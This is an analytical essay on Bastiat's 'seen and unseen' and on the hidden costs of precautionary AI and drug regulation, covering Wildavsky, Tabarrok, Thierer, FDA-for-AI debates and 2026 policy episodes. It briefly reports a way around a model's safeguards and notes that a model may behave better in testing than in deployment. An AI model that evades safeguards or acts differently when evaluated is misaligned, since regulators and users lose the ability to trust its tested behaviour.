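# Bastiat's "seen and unseen" and the hidden costs of precautionary AI rules

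## What did Bastiat mean by the unseen, and how did it become an argument against precaution?

The seen and the unseen is a distinction in economics between the immediate, visible effects of an act and the effects that people can only infer or foresee. It comes from Frédéric Bastiat (1801–1850), a French economist and free-trader who sat in the National Assembly. Bastiat wrote about window panes, soldiers and Belgian iron, but critics of precautionary rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on the distinction too. Suppose a law forbids developers to release a model until an authority has judged it safe. People notice when a released model does harm, but there is no event to report when a good model comes out two years late or nobody builds it at all. The critics conclude that such rules do more harm than people see. Defenders of the rules answer that some risks are also unseen and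 should be counted as well.

Bastiat set out the idea in twelve short chapters in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* in July 1850, about six months before his death. He had lost the first manuscript while moving house and burned the second because he found it too serious. The third consists largely of small scenes with sums. The American journalist Henry Hazlitt borrowed the first of these scenes for *Economics in One Lesson* (1946), which brought Bastiat to post-war American readers.

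### The broken window

The son of Jacques Bonhomme, the French everyman (James Goodfellow in the English of Econlib's *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*), breaks a pane of glass. Thirty onlookers console the father with the same thought: what would become of the glaziers if nobody ever broke a window? The repair costs six francs. Bastiat grants that the glazier gains six francs and that his trade benefits to that extent. But Goodfellow cannot spend the same six francs twice. With the window whole, he would have replaced his worn-out shoes, say, or added a book to his library. If he would have chosen the shoes, the two cases compare like this:

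| | Window broken | Window whole |
|---|---|---|
| Glazier receives | 6 francs | nothing |
| Shoemaker receives | nothing | 6 francs |
| Goodfellow ends up with | a window | a window and a pair of shoes |

Trade as a whole receives six francs either way. Only the last row differs, and from it Bastiat concludes that society is poorer by the value of the window. The onlookers went wrong by leaving out the third person involved, the shoemaker, who never learns that he has lost a sale.

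Economists now use the term "opportunity cost" for what Goodfellow gave up to pay for the repair. It means the value of the best alternative given up when making a choice. Only the best alternative counts because Goodfellow has just six francs. If the shoes and the book each cost that much, he could have bought only one, and he would have picked whichever he valued more. Counting both would overstate the loss, an easy mistake when listing everything a rule has prevented. Working out the opportunity cost also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the window hadn't been broken.

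In his chapter on trade, Bastiat turns from an accident to a law. A French ironmaster would like fifteen francs for a hundred kilograms of iron but has to sell at ten because the Belgians do. He persuades the legislature to ban Belgian iron, and then charges fifteen. He hires more men, and everybody can see them. Goodfellow used to get the iron and a book for his fifteen francs, and now he gets only the iron. Bastiat judges that the ironmaster reasoned "incompletely" rather than "falsely".

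Bastiat did not oppose paying for safety. If national security takes a hundred thousand soldiers and a hundred million francs, he writes, "I have nothing to say." He objects when a politician defends the army because it buys wine and clothing, which treats the army's cost as an argument in its favor. He asks anyone who wants a new government office to prove that its services are worth what the taxpayer pays. A safety rule would pass his test if its protection were worth more to people than it cost them.

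### Machines, and two teachers

The chapter on machines is closer to the AI debate because the visible effect is a harm. Goodfellow, as Econlib's translation calls him, pays two workers a franc each. He devises a system of ropes and weights that halves the work, and dismisses one of them. People see the dismissed man and curse the machine, but they do not see the franc that Goodfellow has saved. He spends it, which pays a worker to make something else, so the country gets the old product and a new one from the same amount of labour. Once competition lowers the price by a franc, the buyer has the spare franc instead of Goodfellow, and the same reasoning applies. The argument does not depend on people buying more of the cheaper product. Bastiat imagines a country where every man already wears a hat. If a machine halves the price of hats and nobody buys more of them, the savings go to other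 trades.

A legislator who forbade the ropes and weights would therefore save a visible job but prevent the making of a product that no one would know to miss. Later critics of precaution adopted this argument almost unchanged. Bastiat is more convincing about where to look for the unseen effects than about how soon they offset the seen ones. He writes that the workers and the money "get together eventually", which may mean a long wait for the worker, and he asserts in a parenthesis that savings always get spent.

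Bastiat makes a broader claim in the pamphlet's introduction, that an act has a series of effects and only the first appears together with its cause. The bad economist considers only that first effect and pursues "a small present good" that brings "a great evil to come" ("large disadvantage in the future" in the Liberty Fund translation). The good economist risks a small present evil for a great later good. Bastiat adds that favourable first effects "almost always" lead to disastrous later ones, and unfavourable first effects to good ones, which is far more than his examples can support. His warning applies equally to speed and caution, since the bad economist could choose a profitable technology that ends in disaster as easily as a comforting ban.

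The introduction also broadens "unseen" to include evils that appear only later. Bastiat says people learn about these delayed effects through experience or foresight. Experience is effective but brutal, because we find out that fire burns by getting burned. Foresight is gentler, and he would like it to replace experience as far as possible. Nobody can learn about the shoemaker's lost sale from experience, though, because that sale never happens.

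### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle also rests on foreseeing harm. It holds, roughly, that possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The legal scholar Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, separates two versions. The weak version permits regulators to act while the science is still uncertain. Its best-known text is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Under the strong version, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation, even when nobody fully understands the threat, and whoever wants to carry on the activity bears the burden of overturning that presumption. Sachs, who defends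 the strong version, gives American drug approval as a working example, because a company may not sell a new medicine until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Critics and defenders of the precautionary principle often assume different standards of proof. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* describes the principle as requiring proof that a product will never harm anyone. Sachs rejects such zero-risk formulas, and would count a law as precautionary even if it only required the proponent to show that benefits outweigh risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* likewise treats the demand for absolute proof as a misconception, since the proponent has to show safety only up to some threshold. Still, bills can be loosely drafted. A Hawaii bill on AI, which Reason quotes, would require regulation of any "substantial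 possible risk" even on "speculative" evidence, and would ask developers for "affirmative proof of safety".

The Rio text refers to "cost-effective" measures, which already gives people a reason to ask what a measure costs, including what it displaces. The strong version of the precautionary principle puts an activity on hold by default, and nobody has the product during the hold. Whether anyone counts that loss depends on how the legislature writes the statute.

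### Trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, extended this kind of reasoning from money spent to discoveries never made. He was already doing so in a letter to a science magazine days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) summed up the standard he thought opponents of nuclear power wanted as "No trials without guarantees against error". He thought the steam engine would have failed that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people run them and fix what breaks. Drawing on the social scientist Herbert Simon, he added that doing nothing new until all the facts are in is itself a form of experiment, and that trying things in the real world is no riskier.

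Wildavsky makes the full argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), whose second chapter is titled "Opportunity Benefits Versus Opportunity Risks". He argues that nobody can be sure how a new thing will turn out before trying it, so a rule that demands this knowledge first forbids the trial. A milder rule only makes trials more expensive, but people then try fewer new things, including some that would have made life safer. Meanwhile the old hazards go on doing harm. In a passage that Reason reprints, Wildavsky locates the danger in "forgoing chances to reduce existing hazards". He wanted regulators to judge by "net benefit" rather than "no harm", phrases that the sociologist Short (1990) quotes in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*.

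The unseen loss in Wildavsky's argument is knowledge, rather than the pair of shoes in Bastiat's example. Because some of that knowledge would have prevented injuries, a precautionary rule can fail by its own standard, safety, apart from what it costs in money. He also counts the money, since richer people tend to live longer. In Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, Walter Olson argues that a regulation costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably loses lives on balance, because the same sum would save more than one life if people kept it, "though we can never know how or whose".

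Of Bastiat's two teachers, experience and foresight, Wildavsky prefers experience, the brutal one. He calls the effort to predict and prevent dangers "anticipation" and the capacity to cope with them once they appear "resilience". Banning a drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can invent drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he accepts that anticipation is the better strategy when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge, but he thinks they seldom do. In his 1979 letter, he still allowed for guarding in advance against the most likely and most dangerous evils.

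*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, uses this reasoning directly against the precautionary principle. It objects that the principle's supporters assume that a regulation does not itself harm health. Its example is a San Francisco law of 2003, which follows the Rio formula closely but leaves out the words "cost-effective". The objection is stronger against that wording than against Rio's.

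Short agrees that both benefits and harms should be counted, but still finds the case for resilience overstated. Wildavsky had reasoned that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so the new things must do more good than harm. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that the public health monitoring that led to such discoveries is partly the work of governments more active than Wildavsky would like. He also raises the question of fairness, since an overall gain is little comfort to people injured by someone else's error.

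Sachs and Wildavsky also disagree about where knowledge comes from. Sachs argues that the burden of proof produces it, because a firm that must show its product is safe before selling it has to do the research. Under the opposite rule, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a firm may deliberately avoid finding out. Wildavsky argues that much of what matters shows up only in use. Each may be right about different products, and how much learning a precautionary rule prevents depends on how much can be learned in a laboratory beforehand. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* later inspired Adam Thierer's defence of permissionless innovation, the default that people may try new technology without prior approval.

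### The invisible graveyard

Bastiat and Wildavsky explain why people overlook certain losses. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, offers a reason why a regulator would go on causing them. His case, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, is the FDA. The agency can go wrong in two ways. A false approval lets a harmful or useless drug through, and a false rejection blocks or delays a good one. (The statisticians' labels are a trap here. Tabarrok's "type I error" is the approval of a bad drug, whereas writers on precaution often use the same label for a false alarm about a safe substance.)

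When a regulator approves a harmful drug, at least some of the victims can be identified, and newspapers tell their stories and blame the agency. Patients also die when it wrongly rejects a good drug, but they die of the disease they already had. No one can say which of them the drug would have saved, so no family knows it has a grievance and no reporter has a story. In Tabarrok's words, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more trial, even when the delay will kill more people than the trial can save. That incentive is weaker where patients know that a promising drug exists and can campaign for it.

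The errors also differ in how long they last. Researchers discover a drug's side effects by continuing to observe it after approval. A drug that never reaches the market produces no such evidence, and Tabarrok thinks that regulators almost never correct a false rejection. Larger trials also cost more, so companies develop fewer drugs, and some of the people in the graveyard needed a drug that no company ever submitted for approval.

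Judging whether the FDA is too cautious requires a view of the right balance between the two kinds of error. Tabarrok cites a model by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm from each kind disease by disease. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective treatment passes its trial. For pancreatic cancer, where about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage survive five years, the best threshold in their model was 27.9%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the standard. These results fit Tabarrok's account for the deadliest diseases but don't prove it, because applying the same statistical convention to every disease, regardless of severity, would produce much the same pattern even if officials weren't fearful.

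### From six francs to a missing invention

Goodfellow had the six francs. If one grants Bastiat that money gets spent, he would certainly have used them for something else, and if he would have paid six francs for shoes, he must have thought the shoes worth at least that much. An observer may not know whether he would have bought the shoes or the book, but can still roughly estimate the loss.

The figure is already less certain for a drug that arrives late. But the drug exists and trials have measured its effect, so researchers can use that effect to estimate how many people would have lived had they received it earlier. They may still disagree about how many would have taken it.

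The loss from an invention that never appeared is much harder to estimate. Someone has to judge how likely people were to make it without the rule, and how much good and harm it would have done. Bastiat's own reasoning also requires counting what the engineers and investors whom the rule turned away did instead, since many of them will have made something else. The loss is the difference in value between what they would have made, which nobody can inspect, and what they did make.

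## What do critics of precautionary AI rules say is being lost?

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, cites Bastiat by name. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) reduces technology policy to the question of whether inventors must get official approval before they build and release something. He thinks they generally should not have to. The default should be "innovation allowed", he argues, and anyone who wants a restriction must first make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, the developer carries the burden of proof instead.

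Thierer's main example is the internet. Until 1989 nobody could lawfully use it for commerce, and a 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending e-mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPANET, was illegal and antisocial. Thierer supposes the people behind these restrictions meant well and couldn't imagine what they were giving up. He calls the loss an opportunity cost, cites Bastiat on the seen and the unseen, and argues that its size became clear only after the ban ended, when online shops, search engines and much else appeared.

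The example is useful because lifting a ban gives people some idea of what it was holding back, which a permanent ban never does. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the repeal from those of everything else that changed, including cheaper computers and the web itself. The handbook also describes a network reserved for government business. The ban was therefore not a safety rule, and lifting it did not mean accepting a danger that someone had warned about.

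### From compliance costs to missing products

Eight years later Thierer applied the argument to AI. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, does not name Bastiat, but his main complaint about precaution is its "unseen costs", which he takes to be mostly forgone innovation. Put together with his book and his later testimony to Congress, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A rule makes developers audit a system, or prove it safe, before they release it. This costs money, and if the rule is vague, investors also face a legal risk that they can't easily judge.
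2. A large company can pay for the lawyers and the paperwork. A start-up often can't.
3. Fewer start-ups enter the market, and those that do enter try fewer things.
4. Developers learn less from trial and error, so products improve more slowly and prices fall more slowly.
5. Some products arrive late and some never arrive. Customers don't complain, because they don't know what they are missing.

Thierer supports these steps mainly with quotations and historical examples. He takes one example from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for cutting off this kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Thierer also concedes that the opportunity cost of inaction "can be hard to quantify". The first two steps are the easiest to check, since a company knows what it spends on compliance, while the last two involve the unseen losses that Bastiat described.

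Instead of prior approval, Thierer would rely mostly on remedies that apply after something goes wrong: negligence suits, class actions, contract law, consumer protection, and many agencies' existing power to recall products. He would add "soft law", voluntary standards and good practices that developers can revise quickly. He argues that a rule written in advance also misses harms that nobody foresaw, so it can fail to protect people while it blocks useful products. He also worries about rules that outlive their purpose. A 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

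Lawsuits are a poor remedy for disasters too large for anyone to compensate, and Thierer makes an exception for such cases. He accepts the strictest controls where harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life, and he includes autonomous weapons in this class. He joins these conditions with "or", so on a literal reading a catastrophic but improbable harm would qualify. Yet he also wants people who fear a risk to prove it with a cost-benefit analysis, and such proof is hardest to get for improbable catastrophes. How much precaution he would allow for AI depends on which passage one gives more weight.

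By September 2025, Adam Thierer had turned his criticism to state legislatures. In a written statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York. He expects states to define terms such as "high risk" differently, and firms to end up following the rules of the strictest large state. He wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), leave oversight of their safety to federal standards bodies, and stop states from demanding audits or impact assessments as a check on bias. He would still let states punish harmful uses under ordinary law, and he is open to new federal rules on transparency or liability.

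Most of the burden he describes to Congress is visible. Companies know they have fifty sets of rules to read, and they can hire lobbyists to complain about them. The unseen part is the small firms that never start. A count of bills overstates the burden, because many never become law.

### Deaths as the unseen cost

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that people will die if AI is slowed down. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he compares today's medicine to the stone age and writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", a line quoted in Axios's *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) quoted a harsher line, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen also calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing.

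These lines do not mention Bastiat, but they make the invisible graveyard argument with much less evidence. Andreessen is talking about systems that nobody has built, rather than drugs that researchers have already tested, and in the quoted passage he does not estimate how many people those systems would save. By writing "any", he also makes no exception for a delay that prevents more deaths than it causes.

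In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, worries more about losing safety than losing products. He grants that AI companies may be putting the world at risk. But he argues that governments have little reason to care about harm that occurs abroad or after the next election, and strong reasons to want AI for weapons and surveillance. He therefore expects regulation to hold back civilian uses and leave the most dangerous ones alone. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments cracked down on civilian power while racing each other to build bombs. He also blames "omission bias", the habit of judging harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by failing to act. This is close to Bastiat's point, though Tabarrok does not cite him.

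Maxwell Tabarrok's other precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. Environmentalists fought for the law, but according to Tabarrok it now obstructs solar and wind farms, while oil and gas enjoy exemptions. He expects permits for AI models to backfire similarly. One reader replied that Tabarrok would need to show that this law is a better guide to AI policy than successes such as the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more basic objection. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires, but think leaving the most advanced AI unregulated is even more dangerous. The essay doesn't answer this objection, because it has a lot about how governments go wrong and only a few lines about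 where the companies' own race leads.

Andreessen put no number on his claim, but Matthew Barnett, another commenter in the same discussion, offered one. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic, and Barnett took this as the direct death toll of pausing AI for a year. By that estimate, a year's pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be justified for people alive today. The estimate favors critics of a pause, since it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year. Kokotajlo thought a well-timed pause would improve the odds by ten points or more. Barnett put the whole risk at not much over 10%, and doubted that a pause would help in the ways people had suggested.

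### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The comparison with drug approval entered policy debate in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking, and restricted access to it. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering whether to require that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug".

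In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, begins with propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and approved for high blood pressure only in 1978. He recalls the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for drugs to be approved, and argues that delaying an AI model could be worse. A drug treats one disease, whereas a general-purpose model can help to read scans, find security flaws and speed up research, so a delay could slow progress across the whole economy. He wants any safety evaluation to count the benefits that it postpones. Instead of an FDA for AI, he proposes voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats, with early access for the people who defend computer networks.

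Chilson's comparison between the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes and the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically lasts is misleading. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work that would be necessary even without a regulator. A delay takes up more of a short-lived model's useful life, but rapid replacement can also limit the harm. If a regulator holds a new model back for three months, most customers go on using the previous one, and they lose only the difference between the two. A patient waiting for the only effective drug may have no alternative. Chilson's point about the whole economy is stronger where the new model can do something that no earlier one could.

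The critics seemed to have won when Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, distanced the president from Hassett's remark and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order invites companies to submit frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. It expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed that clause but warned that a voluntary review could still become a gate that favours established firms and slows innovation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) raised the same possibility but viewed it more favourably. The order sets up a government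 benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a workable mandatory system would need.

Stout's worry came true ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, and officials learned of a way around some of those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to a company statement that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a later notice that Willison (2026) also posted. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

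In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary review but did not publish it. In the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market will not feel free to refuse. The framework was still secret in October, and in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) Conner complained that the public did not know which models it covered. He objects to a president deciding alone and in secret, not to precaution itself, and he wants Congress to write the rules.

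Most of the immediate losses in this episode were visible. Fable's customers knew exactly what they had lost, and OpenAI's chief executive publicly called the restricted launch "bad news". When the government delays a finished model, the company has every reason to complain, and many people already want the product. The graveyard argument applies better to an earlier stage, when a developer hears about Fable and decides not to start.

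### How well the drug comparison fits

Chilson and Hassett disagree about whether drug approval is a good model for AI, but both assume that the two are alike enough to compare. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine that assumption. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They take no position on whether this works well for medicines. They ask what it needs in order to work at all, and compare drugs with frontier AI:

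| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into larger systems, which changes its risks |
| Known harms to test for | Liver damage, for example, with decades of data | Harms that people may not have imagined, with no agreed probabilities |
| Little danger before release | A failed drug sits on the shelf | Someone may steal a model or misuse it during development |
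| A view of who is developing what | Registered trials, insurers, prescribing doctors | Patchy disclosure, and developers who could work unannounced or abroad |

Carpenter and Ezell consider the second row perhaps the most important. Testers who try to make a model misbehave can only try what occurs to them. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in testing than in use.

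They warn that none of this proves approval of AI is impossible. The US government gained the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale in 1906, but it didn't begin reviewing drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof of effectiveness until 1962, after pharmacologists and statisticians had worked out how to provide it. AI testing might mature in a similar way, and regulators might detect large training runs by their use of computing power. But they acknowledge that if regulators learn gradually, the worst accidents could come first and be irreversible.

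The poor fit is a problem for both sides. Hassett's standard of "proven safe" has little meaning without tests that can establish it, and Chilson's graveyard argument also depends on tests. Nobody has run a trial of a frontier model's economic benefits comparable to the trials of a heart drug.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, uses the FDA differently. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) imagines an America with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company announces a medicine that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, and restricts its sale. The startled government offers drug makers a voluntary safety review. Because the review is voluntary and the company has done its own tests, it skips the review and releases the drug. A handful of patients end up in hospital, none fatally ill, and the government bans the drug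 indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no regulation to more than nearly any expert would want.

This is Ball's reading of what happened to Fable, and it challenges Thierer and Chilson's comparison of an approval system with one in which companies release products freely and courts deal with the harm. In his account, the second system lasts only until the first frightening incident, after which officials improvise. The FDA, by contrast, has to give its reasons in writing, and a company can appeal and go to court. Ball does not want an "FDA for AI", but he wants Congress to pass a law that binds both companies and government, with competing private bodies making the technical judgments under public oversight. He had called the June order a disguised licensing system when Trump signed it, and in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he counted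 Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Still, Fable is one case, involving a company already in a bitter dispute with the administration. A government on better terms with Anthropic might have asked for a fix and left the model running.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement titled *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories say that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards are both possible. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that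 would steer it towards complementing people.

Tyler Cowen signed the statement, according to Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and so did Alex Tabarrok, his colleague at George Mason University, according to Basharzad's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026). Cowen had argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should go ahead regardless, and Tabarrok made the invisible graveyard famous. The statement does not clearly conflict with those positions, because it does not propose prior approval, a pause or a new agency, although nothing in the text excludes prior approval from its "guardrails". A person can think the FDA too cautious and still want economists to prepare for mass unemployment. Axios attributes the breadth of the support to wording that the organisers kept "tight and vague", so a signature is weak evidence of which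 rules the signatory would accept.

Other economists read the statement as a call for precaution. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote that he was glad no policymaker had tried to "steer" the steam engine, an example Wildavsky also used in 1979, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, wants more steering than it spells out. He thinks the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that AI development needs to change direction.

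In an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, which had also published Alex Tabarrok's case against the FDA, Mani Basharzad objects that the statement predicts upheaval on thin evidence and words every prediction with "could". He asks where the market failure is, blames Britain's youth unemployment on payroll taxes and minimum wages rather than AI, and warns that rules for harms that have not happened will stifle innovation and protect incumbent firms. He would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. His paraphrase of the statement omits its request for research, the part he should most support if he finds the evidence thin.

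Basharzad also quotes Cochrane's remark that AI is visible everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics" to argue against people who fear job losses. But if AI's effect on productivity is still too small to appear in those statistics, they can't yet show the losses from a restrictive rule either.

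## How large are the unseen costs where someone has measured them?

The best measurements of unseen costs come from products older than AI. Each measurement needs a counterfactual, such as the years before a rule took effect or a country without it. Economists have tried to measure the unseen costs of drug rules this way for more than fifty years.

### New drugs after 1962

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required proof that new drugs were effective, in addition to the FDA's existing test of safety. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman projected from earlier trends in the drug market that companies would have gone on introducing about 41 new drugs a year without this requirement. They introduced 16, according to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). Peltzman also found that American drug introductions had fallen by 54% relative to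 British ones.

The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so such a fall would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless. To check whether they were, Peltzman used the American Medical Association's judgments of individual drugs. Drugs the association judged ineffective were more common before 1963, but they lost market share as doctors learned about them, and their share of total sales was slightly higher after the law than before. Sales of new drugs as a group didn't hold up any better once the FDA was certifying them. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

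The main weakness is that Peltzman attributes the whole shortfall to the law. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, points out that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had one too. The thalidomide scare may have made companies more careful of their own accord. The British comparison partly answers this objection, because Britain had the same scare. So does a later study by Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s and still found that regulation had cut new introductions by 60%.

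Gieringer also objects that Peltzman valued drugs by what people spent on them, since sellers of worthless patent medicines used to make fortunes. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, therefore preferred to count deaths.

### Beta blockers

Critics most often cite deaths attributed to the delayed approval of beta blockers, the family of heart drugs that includes Chilson's example, propranolol. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. Everyone who has estimated the deaths from the delay multiplies the number of lives the drug would save in a year by the length of the delay. Gieringer does this twice, with different starting dates. Townhall's *Here's Why I'm Concerned* (2011) gives a much higher figure.

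| Estimate | Lives saved per year | Delay | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from publication of the timolol trial | 6,500–10,000 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| Gieringer, from the first clinical evidence in 1974 | 6,500–10,000 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
| Townhall, from the mid-1970s | up to 17,000 | about 6 years | up to 100,000 |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, mostly because people disagree about when a reasonable regulator would have granted approval. That is a judgment about evidence, and counting heart attacks can't settle it. The seven-year figure assumes approval based on the 1974 results, years before the trial that supplied the estimate of lives saved.

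All three calculations also assume that nobody took the drug before approval and that every suitable patient took it immediately afterwards. But propranolol had been on the American market since 1968, and doctors were free to prescribe it after a heart attack, though Gieringer notes that they were usually reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA hadn't approved. Doctors were slow to prescribe these drugs even after approval. Nineteen years after the timolol decision, UCSF (2000), the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, was publicising research on the benefits of wider prescribing. If only half the suitable patients would have received the drug, the seven-year estimate falls to between 22,500 and 35,000 deaths, which is still a very large number.

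The FDA delayed beta blockers because some seemed to cause tumours in animals, and it wanted long-term tests before large numbers of people took them for years. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said the policy had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". William Wardell, a critic whom the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* quotes at length, replied that one beta blocker, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, with side effects that were trivial by comparison. But practolol also appears in Gieringer's list of drug disasters, with about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain. Wardell's comparison still holds if his figure of 10,000 is roughly right, but anyone who counts the deaths from delaying a drug should subtract the injuries from taking it, and none of the three estimates does.

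### How much risk of a bad drug is worth taking?

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, avoid the question of dates. Alex Tabarrok cited their results for pancreatic and prostate cancer as evidence of the invisible graveyard, but the full results are less one-sided.

Their counterfactual is a model. They give each disease a severity score between 0 and 1 by adding its deaths to the years people spend disabled by it, weighted by how bad the disability is, and dividing by the number of people who have it or die of it. A useless drug with side effects gets a score of 0.07, which they take from national data on injuries caused by medical treatment. They assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not. For a disease with N patients and severity s, the expected harm is then

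½ × N × (0.07 × α + s × β) + the harm done during the trial

where α is the chance of a false approval and β the chance of a false rejection. The last term covers participants who take a useless drug and, if the drug is good, everyone who has to wait while the trial recruits more people. Montazerhodjat and Lo look for the trial size and pass mark that make the total as small as possible. For pancreatic cancer, a false rejection does about ten times as much harm per patient as a false approval (0.71 against 0.07), so the best pass mark is lenient. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, false approval is the worse mistake.

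| Disease | US cases | Severity | Best false-approval risk (usual standard: 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 32.4 million | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% |

The analysis covered 25 leading causes of death. The usual standard is too strict for twenty of them and too lax for five: diabetes, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. But those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the model. So whether the FDA is generally too cautious depends on whether one counts diseases or patients.

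Under the model, trials for 22 of the 25 diseases would need more participants than a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting the same effect, because missing a good drug for a deadly or common disease does so much harm.

The weak point is the assumption that a drug has even odds of working. If a new pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best false-approval risk rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Few people could say with confidence which of those odds is right for a given drug. The analysis also gives every drug the same side-effect score of 0.07, whether it is a mild pill or a harsh course of chemotherapy.

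### What approval prevents, and what it teaches

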